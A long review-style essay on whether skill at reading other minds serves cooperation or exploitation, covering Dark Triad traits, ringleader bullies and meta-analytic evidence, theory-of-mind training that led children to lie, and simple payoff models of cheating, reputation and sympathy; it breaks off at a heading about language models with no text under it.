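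Skill at reading emotions may still make an unscrupulous person more dangerous. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* tested in Germany and China whether Machiavellian people manipulate others' emotions more if they do well on the Eyes test. Among German women with average or high scores, those who were more Machiavellian reported more emotional manipulation, but the link was not significant among those with low scores. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.05) and explained about 2% of the variation in manipulation. The women were also reporting their own tactics, so some may have overrated their success or hidden it.

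Money games leave out most of what people normally mean by manipulation. The players in these experiments could not talk, flatter, threaten or lie, and they played with strangers they did not expect to meet again. Persuading someone over several months probably requires understanding that person better than deciding how many forints to return does. It also risks giving the manipulator a bad reputation, which an anonymous game does not. So people do not need superior mindreading to exploit others in these games, but it might matter more for forms of exploitation that researchers have not measured.

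### Different ways to manipulate

Szabó's results suggest that the three Dark Triad traits lead people to exploit others in different ways, and that Machiavellian people do so by planning. In a survey of 898 students in Texas, Machiavellianism was unrelated to a lack of planning overall, and men with higher scores planned more than other men. In another survey, of 143 Hungarian students, after adjusting for the other two traits, the only remaining link between Machiavellianism and empathy was a weak tendency to report taking others' perspectives. This agrees with Esperger and Bereczkei's finding about motivation.

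People high in psychopathic traits did worse on the Conflict Stories Task in all three of Szabó's experiments, even though the stories were about manipulation. In the Texas survey, psychopathy was the trait most strongly linked to impulsiveness in both men and women. Such people may exploit whoever is at hand, with little thought about what happens next. *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* similarly contrasts Machiavellian people, who watch for punishment, with psychopathic people, who tend to disregard it. For example, a Machiavellian employee might wait to steal until the auditor is on holiday, while a more psychopathic one might steal in the week of the audit.

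Results for narcissism are less consistent. It was associated with better scores on the Conflict Stories Task in Hungary and worse scores in the first American experiment, although narcissistic students rated their own emotional intelligence highly. Szabó suggests that narcissistic people may use a real understanding of emotions to manipulate others, or may simply believe their own flattering stories. If they believe these stories, they could be persuasive without knowing much about their victims. For example, a man who sincerely thinks he is a brilliant investor could persuade his neighbours to hand over their savings without having to work out which lie would convince them.

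## Ringleader bullies and the dispute over their social skill

Unlike players in the money games, children at school know each other and meet repeatedly. A ringleader who turns a class against one child would seem to need more insight into other people than a student deciding how much money to return in a game. Yet for years, most psychologists who studied aggressive children thought these children understood others poorly.

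### The bully who misreads people

The leading account was Crick and Dodge's 1994 model. Monks (2000), in *The Nature of Bullying in Early Childhood*, explains its six steps. A child takes in what is happening, interprets it, chooses a goal, thinks of possible responses, picks one and carries it out. A fault at any step can lead to aggression. For instance, if someone bumps a boy's tray in a crowded canteen, he may miss the apology, mistake the accident for an attack, and hit back because nothing else occurs to him.

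Psychologists call the tendency to see hostility in ambiguous acts a hostile attribution bias. In later work, Dodge made it part of a "defensive mindset", which also includes watching for threats and being quick to become enraged. Dodge traces this mindset to trauma and threat in early childhood and links it to imprisonment and premature death.

The model fits children who lash out better than it fits children who plan their aggression. In 1987 Dodge and Coie showed boys videos of children provoking each other and asked what the provoker had intended. Boys whose aggression was mostly retaliation saw too much hostility, but boys who used aggression to get something did not. Monks counts bullying as aggression for gain, so on this evidence a typical bully need not misread other children's intentions. However, *Clarifying the Relation between Bullying and Social Cognition* (Failows Neyestani,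 2010) cites a 2005 study by Camodeca and Goossens in which bullies had deficits at every step of the model.

### The case for a skilled ringleader

Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999), in *Bullying and ‘Theory of Mind’*, challenged the image of the powerful but "oafish" bully, which they traced to theories that explain antisocial behaviour by a lack of social skills. They argued that at least some bullies need good mindreading. A ringleader has to choose a suitable victim, get other children to go along with the bullying, and find a time and place where no teacher will notice. They expected mindreading to be particularly useful to ringleaders, and in indirect bullying such as exclusion. They also thought bullies might improve at mindreading through practice, as they devised new ways to hurt the same victim.

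Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999), in *Social cognition and bullying*, used a set of stories to assess how well 193 children aged 7 to 10 understood what people think and feel. A question about feelings might be, for example, how a girl really feels when she laughs along with friends who are teasing her. Ringleaders scored higher than followers, victims and defenders.

Aggression alone cannot explain why ringleaders did better than followers, because followers take part in bullying too. And if understanding other minds were enough to make children kind, the defenders should have done best.

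But the stories did not measure how anyone bullied. A boy might be a ringleader because he is popular and unafraid, and do well on the stories for unrelated reasons. To show that ringleaders use their mindreading to bully, researchers would need to find, for example, that the better mindreaders among them choose their victims more shrewdly or get caught less often.

### Did ringleaders understand thoughts but not feelings?

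In December 1996 Sutton presented results from an earlier sample to the British Psychological Society. *Young bullies graduate to the board* (Laurance, 1996), in The Times, reported that the researchers had given 11 stories to 72 children at three London schools. Ringleaders had a superior understanding of other people's thoughts but not of their feelings, and Sutton said this gap made them "such cold and effective bullies". *School bullies destined for life at the top* (Cooper, 1996), in The Independent, reported the same finding.

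The published study of 193 children does not seem to support this. Its summary mentions no such gap, and Failows Neyestani writes that the bullies in it also scored higher than other children, including defenders, on understanding emotions. Monks, whose thesis Smith and Swettenham supervised, describes the same ringleaders as lacking empathy. They could lack empathy and still score high on the stories, which tested only understanding.

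The gap in the earlier sample may have been due to chance. Monks reports that 8.2% of the Finnish pupils in Salmivalli and colleagues' original study of bullying roles were ringleaders. If ringleaders were equally common in London, there would have been about six among the 72 children and about sixteen among the 193. In a group of six, one or two unusual children could easily create or hide a difference.

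The newspapers also disagreed about what the gap meant. Laurance treated the bullies' failure to do better than others on emotions as an inability to read them, although the bullies could still have been average, and wrote that Sutton saw the same inability in psychopaths. In Cooper's account, Sutton said that psychopaths fail to respond to others' feelings because they lack empathy, not because they lack understanding, which is closer to what later researchers found in offenders. Both newspapers also reported Sutton's suggestion that bullies could make good managers, but this was speculation because Sutton had not tested any managers.

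### Can a bully be socially competent?

Crick and Dodge replied to Sutton and colleagues in 1999, and the argument turned to whether a child who harms others to get what he wants is socially competent. In Crick and Dodge's model, choosing a goal is part of processing a social situation. They had reported in 1996 that children who use aggression for gain view aggression more favourably than other children do and care more about getting things for themselves. According to Monks, this is distorted processing at the model's third step. Under the model, a boy could read everyone in the playground correctly and still process the situation badly because he would rather have the ball than keep a friend.

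Sutton and colleagues answered that behaviour can be undesirable without being incompetent. Smith later applied this point to measurement in *Bullying and Theory of Mind*. Many measures of social competence include social desirability, so a bully may get a low score because he behaves badly. Mindreading is neutral, since people can use it to help or to harm. Sutton (2000) went further in *Bullies* and asked whether bullying might be a common choice that makes sense in certain social settings, rather than a sign of abnormality.

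Suppose two girls want the lead in the school play. One rehearses with the teacher, while the other threatens to reveal the first girl's family secret unless she withdraws. The blackmailer is as competent as the girl who rehearses if competence means getting what one wants, but not if it also means respecting other people's interests. Researchers cannot use test scores to choose between these definitions. But a definition that rules out competent bullies from the start is useless for finding out whether bullies lack skill, so for that purpose Sutton and colleagues were right to separate the skill from its use.

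Crick and Dodge's position is stronger if bullying also defeats the bully's own aims. For example, the blackmailer may get the part but lose her friends. Sutton himself told The Independent that bullies were four times as likely as other children to become criminals. That could reflect poor judgement about the future or other problems, neither of which would mean that bullies misread their classmates.

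### Looking for the same advantage elsewhere

In *Social cognition and moral cognition in bullying*, Gini (2006) gave 204 children aged 8 to 11 stories about thoughts and emotions. Victims had some difficulty with the stories, but bullies did not. Other researchers have cited this study as evidence that bullies are better mindreaders than their peers, but having no difficulty is a weaker result than outscoring the other children.

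Gini found a clearer difference in the children's moral thinking. Aggressive children were more likely to use moral disengagement, which means persuading oneself that the usual standards do not apply. Defenders showed more moral sensitivity. A bully who understands that exclusion hurts may therefore tell himself that this victim deserves it.

Monks studied 104 younger children, aged 4 to 6, at four London primary schools, and found that the bullies were not better at mindreading. They were physically strong, and their classmates tended to reject them. Imuta and colleagues list a 2005 article by Monks and colleagues among the studies that found either no relation or a negative one between mindreading and bullying.

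There are several possible reasons why the younger bullies had no advantage. Bullying at five may consist largely of pushing and grabbing, which take little planning. Children may also need years of practice to become skilled, as Sutton and colleagues proposed. The groups also differed, because the children in Monks's study could name classmates as bullies, victims or defenders but did not pick out all of Salmivalli's roles. The "bullies" may therefore have included children who would count as followers in an older class.

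Results may also depend on who identifies the bullies. Failows Neyestani tested 18 second-graders. Those whom both teachers and classmates rated as bullies did well on mindreading, while those whom only classmates rated as bullies did poorly. With so few children this is only a hint, but two studies of "bullies" may have picked out different kinds of children.

### When mindreading goes with ringleading

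In *Ringleader Bullying*, Stellwagen and Kerig (2013) looked for a personality trait that might explain why some good mindreaders become ringleaders. They studied 62 boys and 38 girls aged 10 to 15 who were inpatients at a state psychiatric facility. Young people with more of the narcissism associated with psychopathy, such as an inflated sense of their own importance, did more ringleading. Better mindreaders did more ringleading if they were high in narcissism, but less if they were low in it.

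One explanation is that narcissism affects what young people want from their peers, and mindreading makes them better at pursuing it. A boy who craves admiration and can tell that his classmates are nervous about being left out can use their fear to gather a following against somebody. Another boy who notices the same fear but doesn't crave admiration may see that bullying would frighten them and decide against it.

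The finding needs confirmation in ordinary schools. Psychiatric inpatients have problems that most ringleaders do not, and 100 people is a small sample for testing whether one trait changes the effect of another. The researchers measured only association, so they cannot rule out that leading a gang successfully makes a child more narcissistic.

Peeters and colleagues (2010), in *Clueless or powerful?*, also found signs that bullies are a mixed group. They identified 120 bullies among 806 eighth-grade pupils by asking classmates, and compared them with 50 other pupils. The bullies fell into three types, one of which was popular and socially intelligent. Imuta and colleagues distinguish adolescents who bully to manipulate others and gain power from those who bully in reaction to perceived threats, have slight deficits in social intelligence and are low in the social order. The number of types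 is less certain, because the researchers used cluster analysis, a statistical method that can divide people into groups even when they differ only by degree.

### What 128 studies found

Imuta and colleagues combined 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents aged 3 to 18 in the first meta-analysis to cover mindreading and bullying. The table gives the average correlation between each ability or reaction and how much a child takes on each role, with the 95% interval in brackets.

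| | Bullies | Followers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | −0.18 (−0.21 to −0.14) | −0.22 (−0.29 to −0.15) | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.30) |
| Cognitive empathy | −0.14 (−0.18 to −0.09) | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.01) | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.23) |
| Affective theory of mind | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.08) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| Cognitive theory of mind | −0.003 (−0.13 to 0.13) | 0.08 (−0.08 to 0.23) | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.40) |

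Children who bullied more had less empathy of both kinds, but their mindreading was no better or worse than other children's. The table does not support Sutton and colleagues' ranking of the roles. Followers' mindreading estimates are slightly higher than bullies', but the intervals overlap too much for the order to mean much. Defenders, whom the ringleaders had outscored, are the only group in the table with a clear mindreading advantage.

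However, the column for bullies does not test ringleaders alone. Imuta and colleagues found results on bullies in 91 studies but on followers in only 21, so most of the 91 studies probably did not separate ringleaders from followers. Combining the two groups would dilute any advantage that only ringleaders have.

Imuta and colleagues also expected social insight to matter more for relational bullying, such as exclusion and rumours, than for hitting, but the average correlations were nearly the same, at −0.15 for physical bullying and −0.14 for both verbal and relational bullying. These figures combine empathy with mindreading, so they do not show whether relational bullies are better mindreaders than physical ones. Monks cites correlations of 0.58 to 0.87 between overt and relational aggression, so there may be few purely physical or purely relational bullies to compare.

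Björkqvist and colleagues had earlier reported evidence that seems to strongly support the view that bullies are socially skilled. According to Monks, social intelligence correlated at 0.55 with indirect aggression, 0.39 with verbal aggression and 0.22 with physical aggression. But similar findings that Monks cites relied on peers' ratings of social intelligence. Pupils who watch a classmate turn everyone against a victim may rate her highly because they assume she must understand people well. The correlation would then partly reflect her reputation rather than her insight.

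### Neither oafish nor masterful

The estimated correlation between bullying and cognitive theory of mind is almost exactly zero, whereas it should be clearly negative if bullies were typically socially inept and clearly positive if they were typically masterful. The interval leaves room for a slight deficit or advantage in bullies as a whole, but not a large one. Across that interval, in a random pair of one child from the half who bully more and one from the half who bully less, the child who bullies more would be the better mindreader 44% to 56% of the time.

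Bullies can differ in social skill even if the average is zero. Imuta and colleagues suggest that skilled and unskilled bullies may cancel each other out, which would fit the three types that Peeters and colleagues found. Among the psychiatric inpatients, a positive relation in narcissistic children could also offset a negative one in the rest, giving an average near zero.

This explanation is plausible but needs testing, because it could account for any average of zero. If half of all bullies scored half a standard deviation above other children and half scored the same distance below, bullies' scores would spread about 12% more widely than everyone else's, a difference that would take a large sample to detect. It would be easier to classify bullies beforehand, by whether they attack for status or in response to a supposed threat, and compare the groups' mindreading.

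The meta-analysis also doesn't support the idea that bullies become more skilled with practice. The overall relation between bullying and social and emotional abilities became more negative with age, from −0.12 in elementary school to −0.23 in high school. But most of those results concern empathy, and age made no significant difference once Imuta and colleagues controlled for which ability each study measured and who reported the bullying. These figures don't show whether experienced ringleaders read minds better than they did when they started.

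### Questionnaires for empathy, tasks for mindreading

The contrast between empathy and mindreading seems to fit the usual account of cold exploiters, who know what others feel but do not care, but it could also come from how the two were measured. Every study of empathy in the meta-analysis used questionnaires, and every study of mindreading used tasks. When Imuta and colleagues grouped the results by method, the average correlation with bullying was −0.16 for self-report questionnaires and 0.01 for tasks, but these groups contain largely the same results as the empathy and mindreading groups. No analysis of these studies can therefore show whether the difference comes from empathy and mindreading, from the methods, or from both.

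Imuta and colleagues use "cognitive empathy" to mean nearly the same thing as affective theory of mind, yet the questionnaires gave a correlation with bullying of −0.14 and the tasks one of −0.04. If bullies really found emotions hard to work out, the tasks should have shown this too, which is a reason to doubt the questionnaires. But the intervals overlap, so the two methods may disagree less than the averages suggest.

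Imuta and colleagues think the questionnaires may measure motivation more than ability. Bullies would then be able to read minds but have little inclination to, like the prisoners who took the avatar's view only when asked. The tasks didn't test this, because they all prompted the children to think about minds.

Another possible explanation is that some children are franker than others. A boy who admits to bullying may also admit that he doesn't care about other people's feelings, while a boy who wants to look good denies both. The two answers would then correlate even if the boys were equally empathetic. Consistent with this, the overall correlation between bullying and social and emotional abilities was −0.17 when children reported their own bullying but only −0.07 when their classmates reported it. But classmates' reports also have faults, such as missing children who bully only occasionally,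 and the difference between the two correlations was no longer significant after adjustment for age and the ability each study had measured.

Researchers could settle much of this by testing how accurately bullies name other people's emotions, recording their physical reactions to someone's distress, and asking the bullies about both.

### What defenders do with the same ability

Mindreading tasks had an average correlation of 0.25 with defending, as did self-report questionnaires. On cognitive theory of mind, a child from the half who defend more would outscore one from the half who defend less about 61% of the time. Tasks like these should therefore have detected an advantage or deficit of that size in bullies. This helps to rule out explaining the bullies' results by saying that the tasks are too crude to correlate with how children behave in the playground.

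Mindreading can help a would-be defender notice that the victim's smile is forced, guess whether the bully will back down, and judge which classmates would support her. She may also need enough social standing to step in safely. *Moral Disengagement Resources*, a web page on bullying research, summarises a study of 211 primary school pupils in which better mindreaders were more likely to defend victims, and among boys this link was stronger for those whom their classmates liked more.

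The correlations do not show that mindreading causes children to defend others, because the meta-analysis includes only studies that measured abilities and bullying at the same time. Imuta and colleagues suggest that defending may make a child popular, and that popular children get more practice at understanding people. Measuring both at once may also be why the meta-analysis found no relation between mindreading and being a victim. By contrast, King's College London's *Childhood Theory of Mind may predict bullying victimisation* reports that researchers who collected data on 2,232 British children identified early mindreading as a marker for later victimisation.

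Sutton's findings differ from those of Imuta and colleagues, but their advice to schools is similar. Sutton told The Independent that teaching bullies to understand their victims might only make them better at bullying, and that schools should do more with defenders. Imuta and colleagues recommend motivating bullies to care about others' feelings, and helping their classmates get better at taking perspectives and standing up for victims. If bullies already understand others about as well as most children do, more lessons in understanding would not give them the concern they seem to lack.

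## Why an accurate model of another person can serve cooperation or exploitation

Sutton warned that lessons in understanding victims might only make bullies better at bullying. This warning assumes that the same knowledge can serve good or bad purposes. Researchers have tested a similar idea by teaching children to think about other people's minds. In one experiment the children began to lie for their own gain, and in another out of politeness.

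### Honest three-year-olds who learned to lie

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding et al., 2015) began with a hiding game, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. Each child picked a favourite sticker and could keep it only by winning ten candies. While the researcher's eyes were closed, the child hid a candy under one of two cups. The researcher then asked where it was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the wrong cup. The experiment continued with 42 children, aged about three, who had told the truth on all ten trials and lost every candy.

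Ding and colleagues randomly assigned these children to two kinds of training, each with six sessions, one every other day. One group learned about false beliefs. For example, a child saw a pencil box, said what was probably in it, and found out that it did not contain pencils. The child then had to work out what somebody else would think was inside. The control group worked on problems about quantities instead.

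When the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about false beliefs lied in about six of ten rounds, while the control children lied in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio (2015). The effect lasted more than a month.

The children were randomly assigned to their training, so the lessons about minds probably caused the lying. The children presumably already wanted the candy, and the lessons seem to have given them a way to get it by teaching them that the researcher could believe something false. But the pencil box is itself a trick that an adult plays on a child, and some children may have learned from it that tricking people is allowed. The Association for Psychological Science notes that the study could not show which part of the training mattered.

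*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) followed 97 children without training them, testing them three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Understanding that people want different things and understanding that people can lack knowledge each predicted how the children's lying developed, but understanding false beliefs did not. Both predictors could help in the hiding game, where the child wants the candy and the researcher hasn't seen where it is. Impulse control also predicted lying, perhaps because a liar has to resist pointing to the right cup.

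### Lies that spare someone's feelings

In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave children aged 9 and 10 a reason to tell a kinder sort of lie. An assistant gave each child a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag, said she had chosen it personally, and later asked whether the child liked it. Another assistant then asked the same question while the first was away. Children who praised the present to the giver but admitted to the other assistant that they disliked it had told a prosocial lie.

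The researchers excluded 35 children who already told such lies and 14 who did not finish the study, leaving 66. Over four weekly sessions, one group discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes, while a control group read stories about physical events. Two weeks later, the discussion group averaged 0.81 on a scale of prosocial lying from 0 to 2, compared with 0.21 for the control group. After six months, the averages were 0.38 and 0.44, so the effect had disappeared.

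Gao and colleagues had removed a story about a white lie, so the lessons included no kind lies. In one of the stories they used, a girl gets a friend off a swing by falsely saying that the friend's mother wants the friend home. In another, a beggar who is secretly rich tells a businessman that he cannot afford food. Children who had studied these selfish lies later told polite ones, presumably because they now faced someone who might be hurt and there was no candy to win.

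This evidence is weaker than it looks. All the children in each group were taught together by one student teacher, so the results could reflect a better teacher as well as better lessons. A child may also praise a gift of a garbage bag to avoid an awkward moment for himself, without much thought for the giver. However, *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of 109 children, found that lying to win something for another person was also related to understanding false beliefs.

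### Are better mindreaders kinder?

If mindreading can serve both cooperation and exploitation, we would expect some good mindreaders not to be kind, but good mindreaders could still be kinder on average. Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children who were better at mindreading helped, cooperated and comforted others more, with an average correlation of 0.19. The correlation was about the same whether the tests concerned thoughts or emotions, and slightly stronger in children aged six and over.

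Mindreading accounts for less than 4% of the variation in children's prosocial behaviour, an association that Imuta and colleagues call relatively weak. A randomly chosen child from the better half of mindreaders will be more prosocial than a randomly chosen child from the worse half about 59% of the time.

Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of mind, empathy, and prosocial behavior in children and adolescent*, found a slightly higher correlation between mindreading and prosocial behaviour, 0.24, in 24 studies of people aged 2 to 19. The correlation for empathy, from a separate set of 29 studies, was 0.36. Self-report may explain some of the mindreading correlation, because in some studies young people rated their own perspective-taking. If they also rated their own kindness, a wish to look good could have influenced both answers. The correlation was 0.28 when young people rated their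 own prosocial behaviour, 0.17 when teachers rated it and 0.12 when parents did, though these differences were not significant.

Qiu and colleagues describe theory of mind as a neutral tool, which fits the training experiments. They also argue that prosocial behaviour requires both mindreading and empathy, but that claim is too strong for correlations of this size, and very young children may be an exception. The psychologist Martin Hoffman proposed that another person's distress upsets toddlers before they can clearly separate it from their own, and that they learn to comfort others because it makes them feel better too. On this view, kindness can begin without much mindreading. An older child who can take another's perspective is better at choosing what will help. For example, she may realise that a classmate who has wet himself wants a jumper to tie round his waist and doesn't want people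 watching.

### The same accuracy with different aims

Suppose two roofers go from door to door. The honest one looks for people who need a repair and will pay for it, and the dishonest one looks for people who will believe that a sound roof is rotten. For each roofer, half of all homeowners are favourable. He earns 4 from an offer to a favourable homeowner and loses 4 on an offer to an unfavourable one, through wasted time or trouble with the police. He judges each homeowner correctly with probability a, and makes offers only to those he judges favourable.

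He therefore makes an offer to a share a of the favourable half and, by mistake, to a share 1 − a of the unfavourable half. His average earnings per homeowner are:

½ × a × 4 − ½ × (1 − a) × 4 = 2(2a − 1)

A roofer who guesses (a = 0.5) earns nothing, and one who is right 90% of the time earns 1.6. The same formula applies to both men because it does not include their aims.

The homeowners' results depend on the roofer's aim. Suppose a favourable homeowner who gets an offer gains 4 from the honest roofer or loses 4 to the dishonest one, and an unfavourable homeowner neither gains nor loses. The average gain or loss across all homeowners is then ½ × a × 4, or 2a.

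| Accuracy | Either roofer earns | Homeowner's average with honest roofer | Homeowner's average with dishonest roofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 |

Better mindreading makes an honest roofer more useful to his customers and a dishonest one more harmful. Both benefit equally from the skill, so they have equal reason to acquire it.

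The value of mindreading also depends on how common favourable people are. If 80% of homeowners are favourable, a roofer who makes an offer to everyone earns 2.4 on average without judging anybody. A roofer who makes offers only to those he judges favourable, and is right 70% of the time, earns 2.0 because he passes over too many favourable homeowners. He would have to be right more than 80% of the time to gain from being selective. An exploiter surrounded by easy targets can therefore do well without insight, as the Machiavellian players did in the money games.

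### Humphrey's inner eye

In *The social function of intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that human intelligence evolved for both cooperation and exploitation. He asked why apes and humans are so much cleverer than they seem to need to be. He thought most practical skills, such as getting termites out of a mound, take only trial and error or imitation. Other group members pose harder problems because they react to what one does. Each member gains by keeping the group together, but also by exploiting and outmanoeuvring the others. If those who outwit their rivals have more offspring, the next generation will face cleverer rivals and need to be cleverer still, a process Humphrey compares to a ratchet.

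Humphrey (1982), in *Consciousness*, added an explanation of how people came to understand each other so well. He imagines ancestors who could not observe their own minds but could still learn, by watching, that someone who has not eaten for five hours tends to look in the larder. A person who can introspect has a short cut, because she notices that she feels hungry before she goes to the larder and assumes that others go for the same reason. Humphrey calls this ability an inner eye and made it the theme of a later book, *The Inner Eye*.

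Humphrey argued that early humans' dependence on sharing and trust gave each of them unprecedented opportunities to outmanoeuvre the rest. In his account, natural selection favoured those whose inner eye gave them the greatest insight into human nature, whether or not they used it kindly. One of his examples of a conscious strategist is Iago, who destroys Othello by working on his jealousy.

Humphrey subtitled this story about the distant past "a just-so story". In 1976 he had admitted that researchers had no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence across species, which they would need to test his theory. Introspection is also a good guide only to people who resemble oneself. A man who rarely feels guilt cannot learn from his own mind how guilt will affect his brother. He would have to learn it by watching, as the ancestors in Humphrey's story did. If he relied on introspection,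 he would expect others to feel less guilt than they do, as the antisocial investors in the trust game may have done.

### Exploiting someone else's mindreading

The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins noticed that mindreading can also make an animal easier to exploit. According to the College of the Holy Cross' *Class Notes*, they used the word broadly to mean the ability to guess what another animal will do, which does not require any idea that the other animal has beliefs.

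Suppose a dog has learned that bared teeth usually come before a bite, and backs away when it sees them. This is useful mindreading in the sense that Krebs and Dawkins (1984) use the word in *Animal signals*. But another dog can now get a bone by baring its teeth, even if it has no intention of biting. Krebs and Dawkins wrote that an animal's attempt to read a manipulator gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". They thought that manipulation could evolve without mindreading, but that mindreading probably often evolves first and makes manipulation easier to evolve.

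Something similar can happen to people. A woman buying a car may have found that honest sellers usually look her in the eye. A dishonest seller who knows this can practise a steady gaze, and she will trust him more than she would if she ignored his face and asked for the service history. He needs only a rough idea of what buyers look for, because she will take his gaze as a sign of honesty when she tries to judge him.

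Victims can adapt, however. According to Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Krebs and Dawkins expected manipulators and sceptical receivers with conflicting interests to enter an arms race, in which signals take more and more effort and resources to produce. When the two sides have common interests, they expected signals that take little effort to be enough, and called these "conspiratorial whispers". For example, two friends can agree to leave a party by exchanging a glance, but a stranger who wants a loan may have to produce payslips and a guarantor.

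The roofers earn equally only if we ignore what homeowners choose to reveal. A homeowner who needs a repair has good reason to tell the honest roofer, but a gullible homeowner has good reason to hide his gullibility from the dishonest one. With the same general skill, a cooperator may therefore get a more accurate picture of his partner than a cheat can get of his victim.

### A strategy that pays while it is rare

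Mealey (1995), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, asked whether someone could succeed with Humphrey's kind of mindreading but without the emotions that normally go with it. She thought sociopaths, her term for people who largely lack love, guilt and empathy, do this, developing a theory of mind but using it purely as a tool.

Mealey drew on the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, who held that social emotions keep people cooperating when cheating would benefit them more in the short term. Guilt, for instance, makes people feel bad about a lie even when they gain from it. People without such emotions can cheat without this restraint. Mealey argued that natural selection has not made most people cheats because cheating is advantageous only while it is rare.

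Suppose a cheat gains 10 from anyone who believes him and loses 10 to anyone who checks his story, while an honest deal earns 4. Cheating earns 8 on average if 10% of people check, the same as honesty if 30% check, and nothing if half check. More people check as cheats become more common, so the number of cheats should settle at the level where about 30% of people check.

Mealey proposed that some people take up this way of life because their genes make them cheat almost anywhere, while others turn to cheating mainly because of a disadvantaged upbringing. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called her evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and said that she read too much into the genetic evidence. A later commentary, *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis* (2004), argued that at least one other hypothesis explained her data equally well. The rarity of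 psychopathy proves little, because a trait that simply harmed the people who had it would be rare too. *Is it good to be bad*, a review of evolutionary research on psychopathy, proposes that whether psychopathic traits help or harm a person can depend on that person's environment, development and culture.

The point about rarity does not require genes for cheating, because people can learn to lie more when lies work and to stop when too many listeners check.

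### Knowing the average and knowing the person

Mealey also suggested that unemotional people might predict others better than warm people, at least in some situations. Her evidence was a 1970 study by Geis and Levy, in which people guessed how others had answered a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes. High scorers on Machiavellianism guessed more accurately than low scorers, but they did so by assuming that everyone was about average. Low scorers could tell more Machiavellian people from less Machiavellian ones, but they greatly underestimated how Machiavellian both groups were.

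Suppose two people score 80 and 120 on a trait that predicts cheating. Someone who guesses 100 for each is wrong by 20 both times. Someone who guesses 55 and 95 is wrong by 25 both times but knows which of the two is more likely to cheat her. The first method may be good enough for dealing with a stream of strangers, but it is useless for choosing a business partner. The roofer who treats every homeowner as average has an accuracy of only 0.5 and, if half of them are unfavourable, earns nothing.

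Mealey therefore predicted that sociopaths would do better than average in games with randomly changing partners, but worse in repeated games with partners they had chosen. She could not test this because in the two relevant studies she knew of, sociopaths had played only against each other. She also suggested that sociopaths may become excellent predictors of other people's behaviour, but later evidence shows that people with more psychopathic traits do slightly worse on mindreading tests on average.

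### Repeated dealings, reputation and the choice of partners

Outside the laboratory, people often meet again, hear about each other's conduct and choose whom to deal with. All of this favours cooperators, so although people can use mindreading to exploit others, doing so may not usually benefit them.

Suppose that cooperating with someone pays 4 a round, and that after each round there is a probability w of another. The expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + …, which equals 1/(1 − w), so a cooperator can expect to earn 4/(1 − w) in total. Cheating pays 10, but only once, because the victim then refuses to deal with the cheat again. Cheating wins if:

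10 > 4/(1 − w), which means w < 0.6

If two people have an even chance of meeting again, cooperation earns 8 and cheating is better. If the chance is 90%, cooperation earns 40 and becomes the better choice. A hotel guest who will never return may therefore have a selfish reason to leave without paying, while a regular has a selfish reason to settle the bill.

Reputation can deter cheating even when another meeting is unlikely. With an even chance of meeting again, the cheat is only 2 better off than the cooperator. Suppose he has one other potential customer, whose business would also be worth 8. If there is more than a one-in-four chance that this customer hears about the fraud and stays away, cheating leaves him worse off on average.

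Partner choice matters because cooperators can avoid known cheats and deal with each other. Even a skilled mindreader can't use the skill on people if everybody avoids him. Mealey points out that someone in that position loses the chance to exploit people as well as to cooperate with them.

But these restraints work only on people who care about the future. If a man values each round only half as much as the one before it, a 90% chance of meeting again counts for him as 45%, below the threshold of 60%, so he will take 10 now even though cooperation would eventually bring him 40. Many psychopathic people are impulsive, so Mealey argued that penalties for them must be swift and predictable as well as severe.

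A patient exploiter can instead use mindreading to look for situations where the restraints are weak. He may guess, for example, that a victim is too ashamed to tell anybody. He can also behave well for years to earn the trust he needs for one large fraud.

Repeated interaction protects victims only if they can refuse to continue. A bullied child has to return to the same classroom the next morning. If a victim cannot leave or retaliate, the exploiter collects 10 in every round instead of once, and cheating beats cooperation however likely they are to meet again. Somebody else then has to penalize the exploiter, such as a teacher who intervenes or classmates who stop admiring the ringleader.

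### A reason to benefit the other person

By itself, mindreading only lets a selfish person predict how someone will respond if he helps or cheats her. Repeated dealings, reputation and partner choice give him a reason to leave her better off.

That reason can be entirely selfish, so cooperation is not always prosocial. Someone who cooperates only because w is above 0.6 will stop if his partner announces that she is emigrating, just as the Machiavellian students gave less when nobody could punish them.

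Concern for others can restrain people even when they will not meet again. Humphrey wrote in 1976 that social animals differ from chess players because sympathy tempers their selfishness, by which he meant that they partly adopt a partner's goals as their own. Suppose that cooperation gives each person 4 points, while a cheat gains 10 and the victim loses 4. Someone who counts the other person's gains and losses at a fraction c of his own values cooperation at 4 + 4c and cheating at 10 − 4c. In a single meeting, he will cooperate only if c is above 0.75, which is a great deal of concern for a stranger. With an even chance of meeting again after each round, he values cooperation at 8 + 8c and cheating at 10 − 4c, so he will cooperate if c is above about 0.17. Mild sympathy can therefore be enough if people may meet again.

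## Language models pushed towards dark traits

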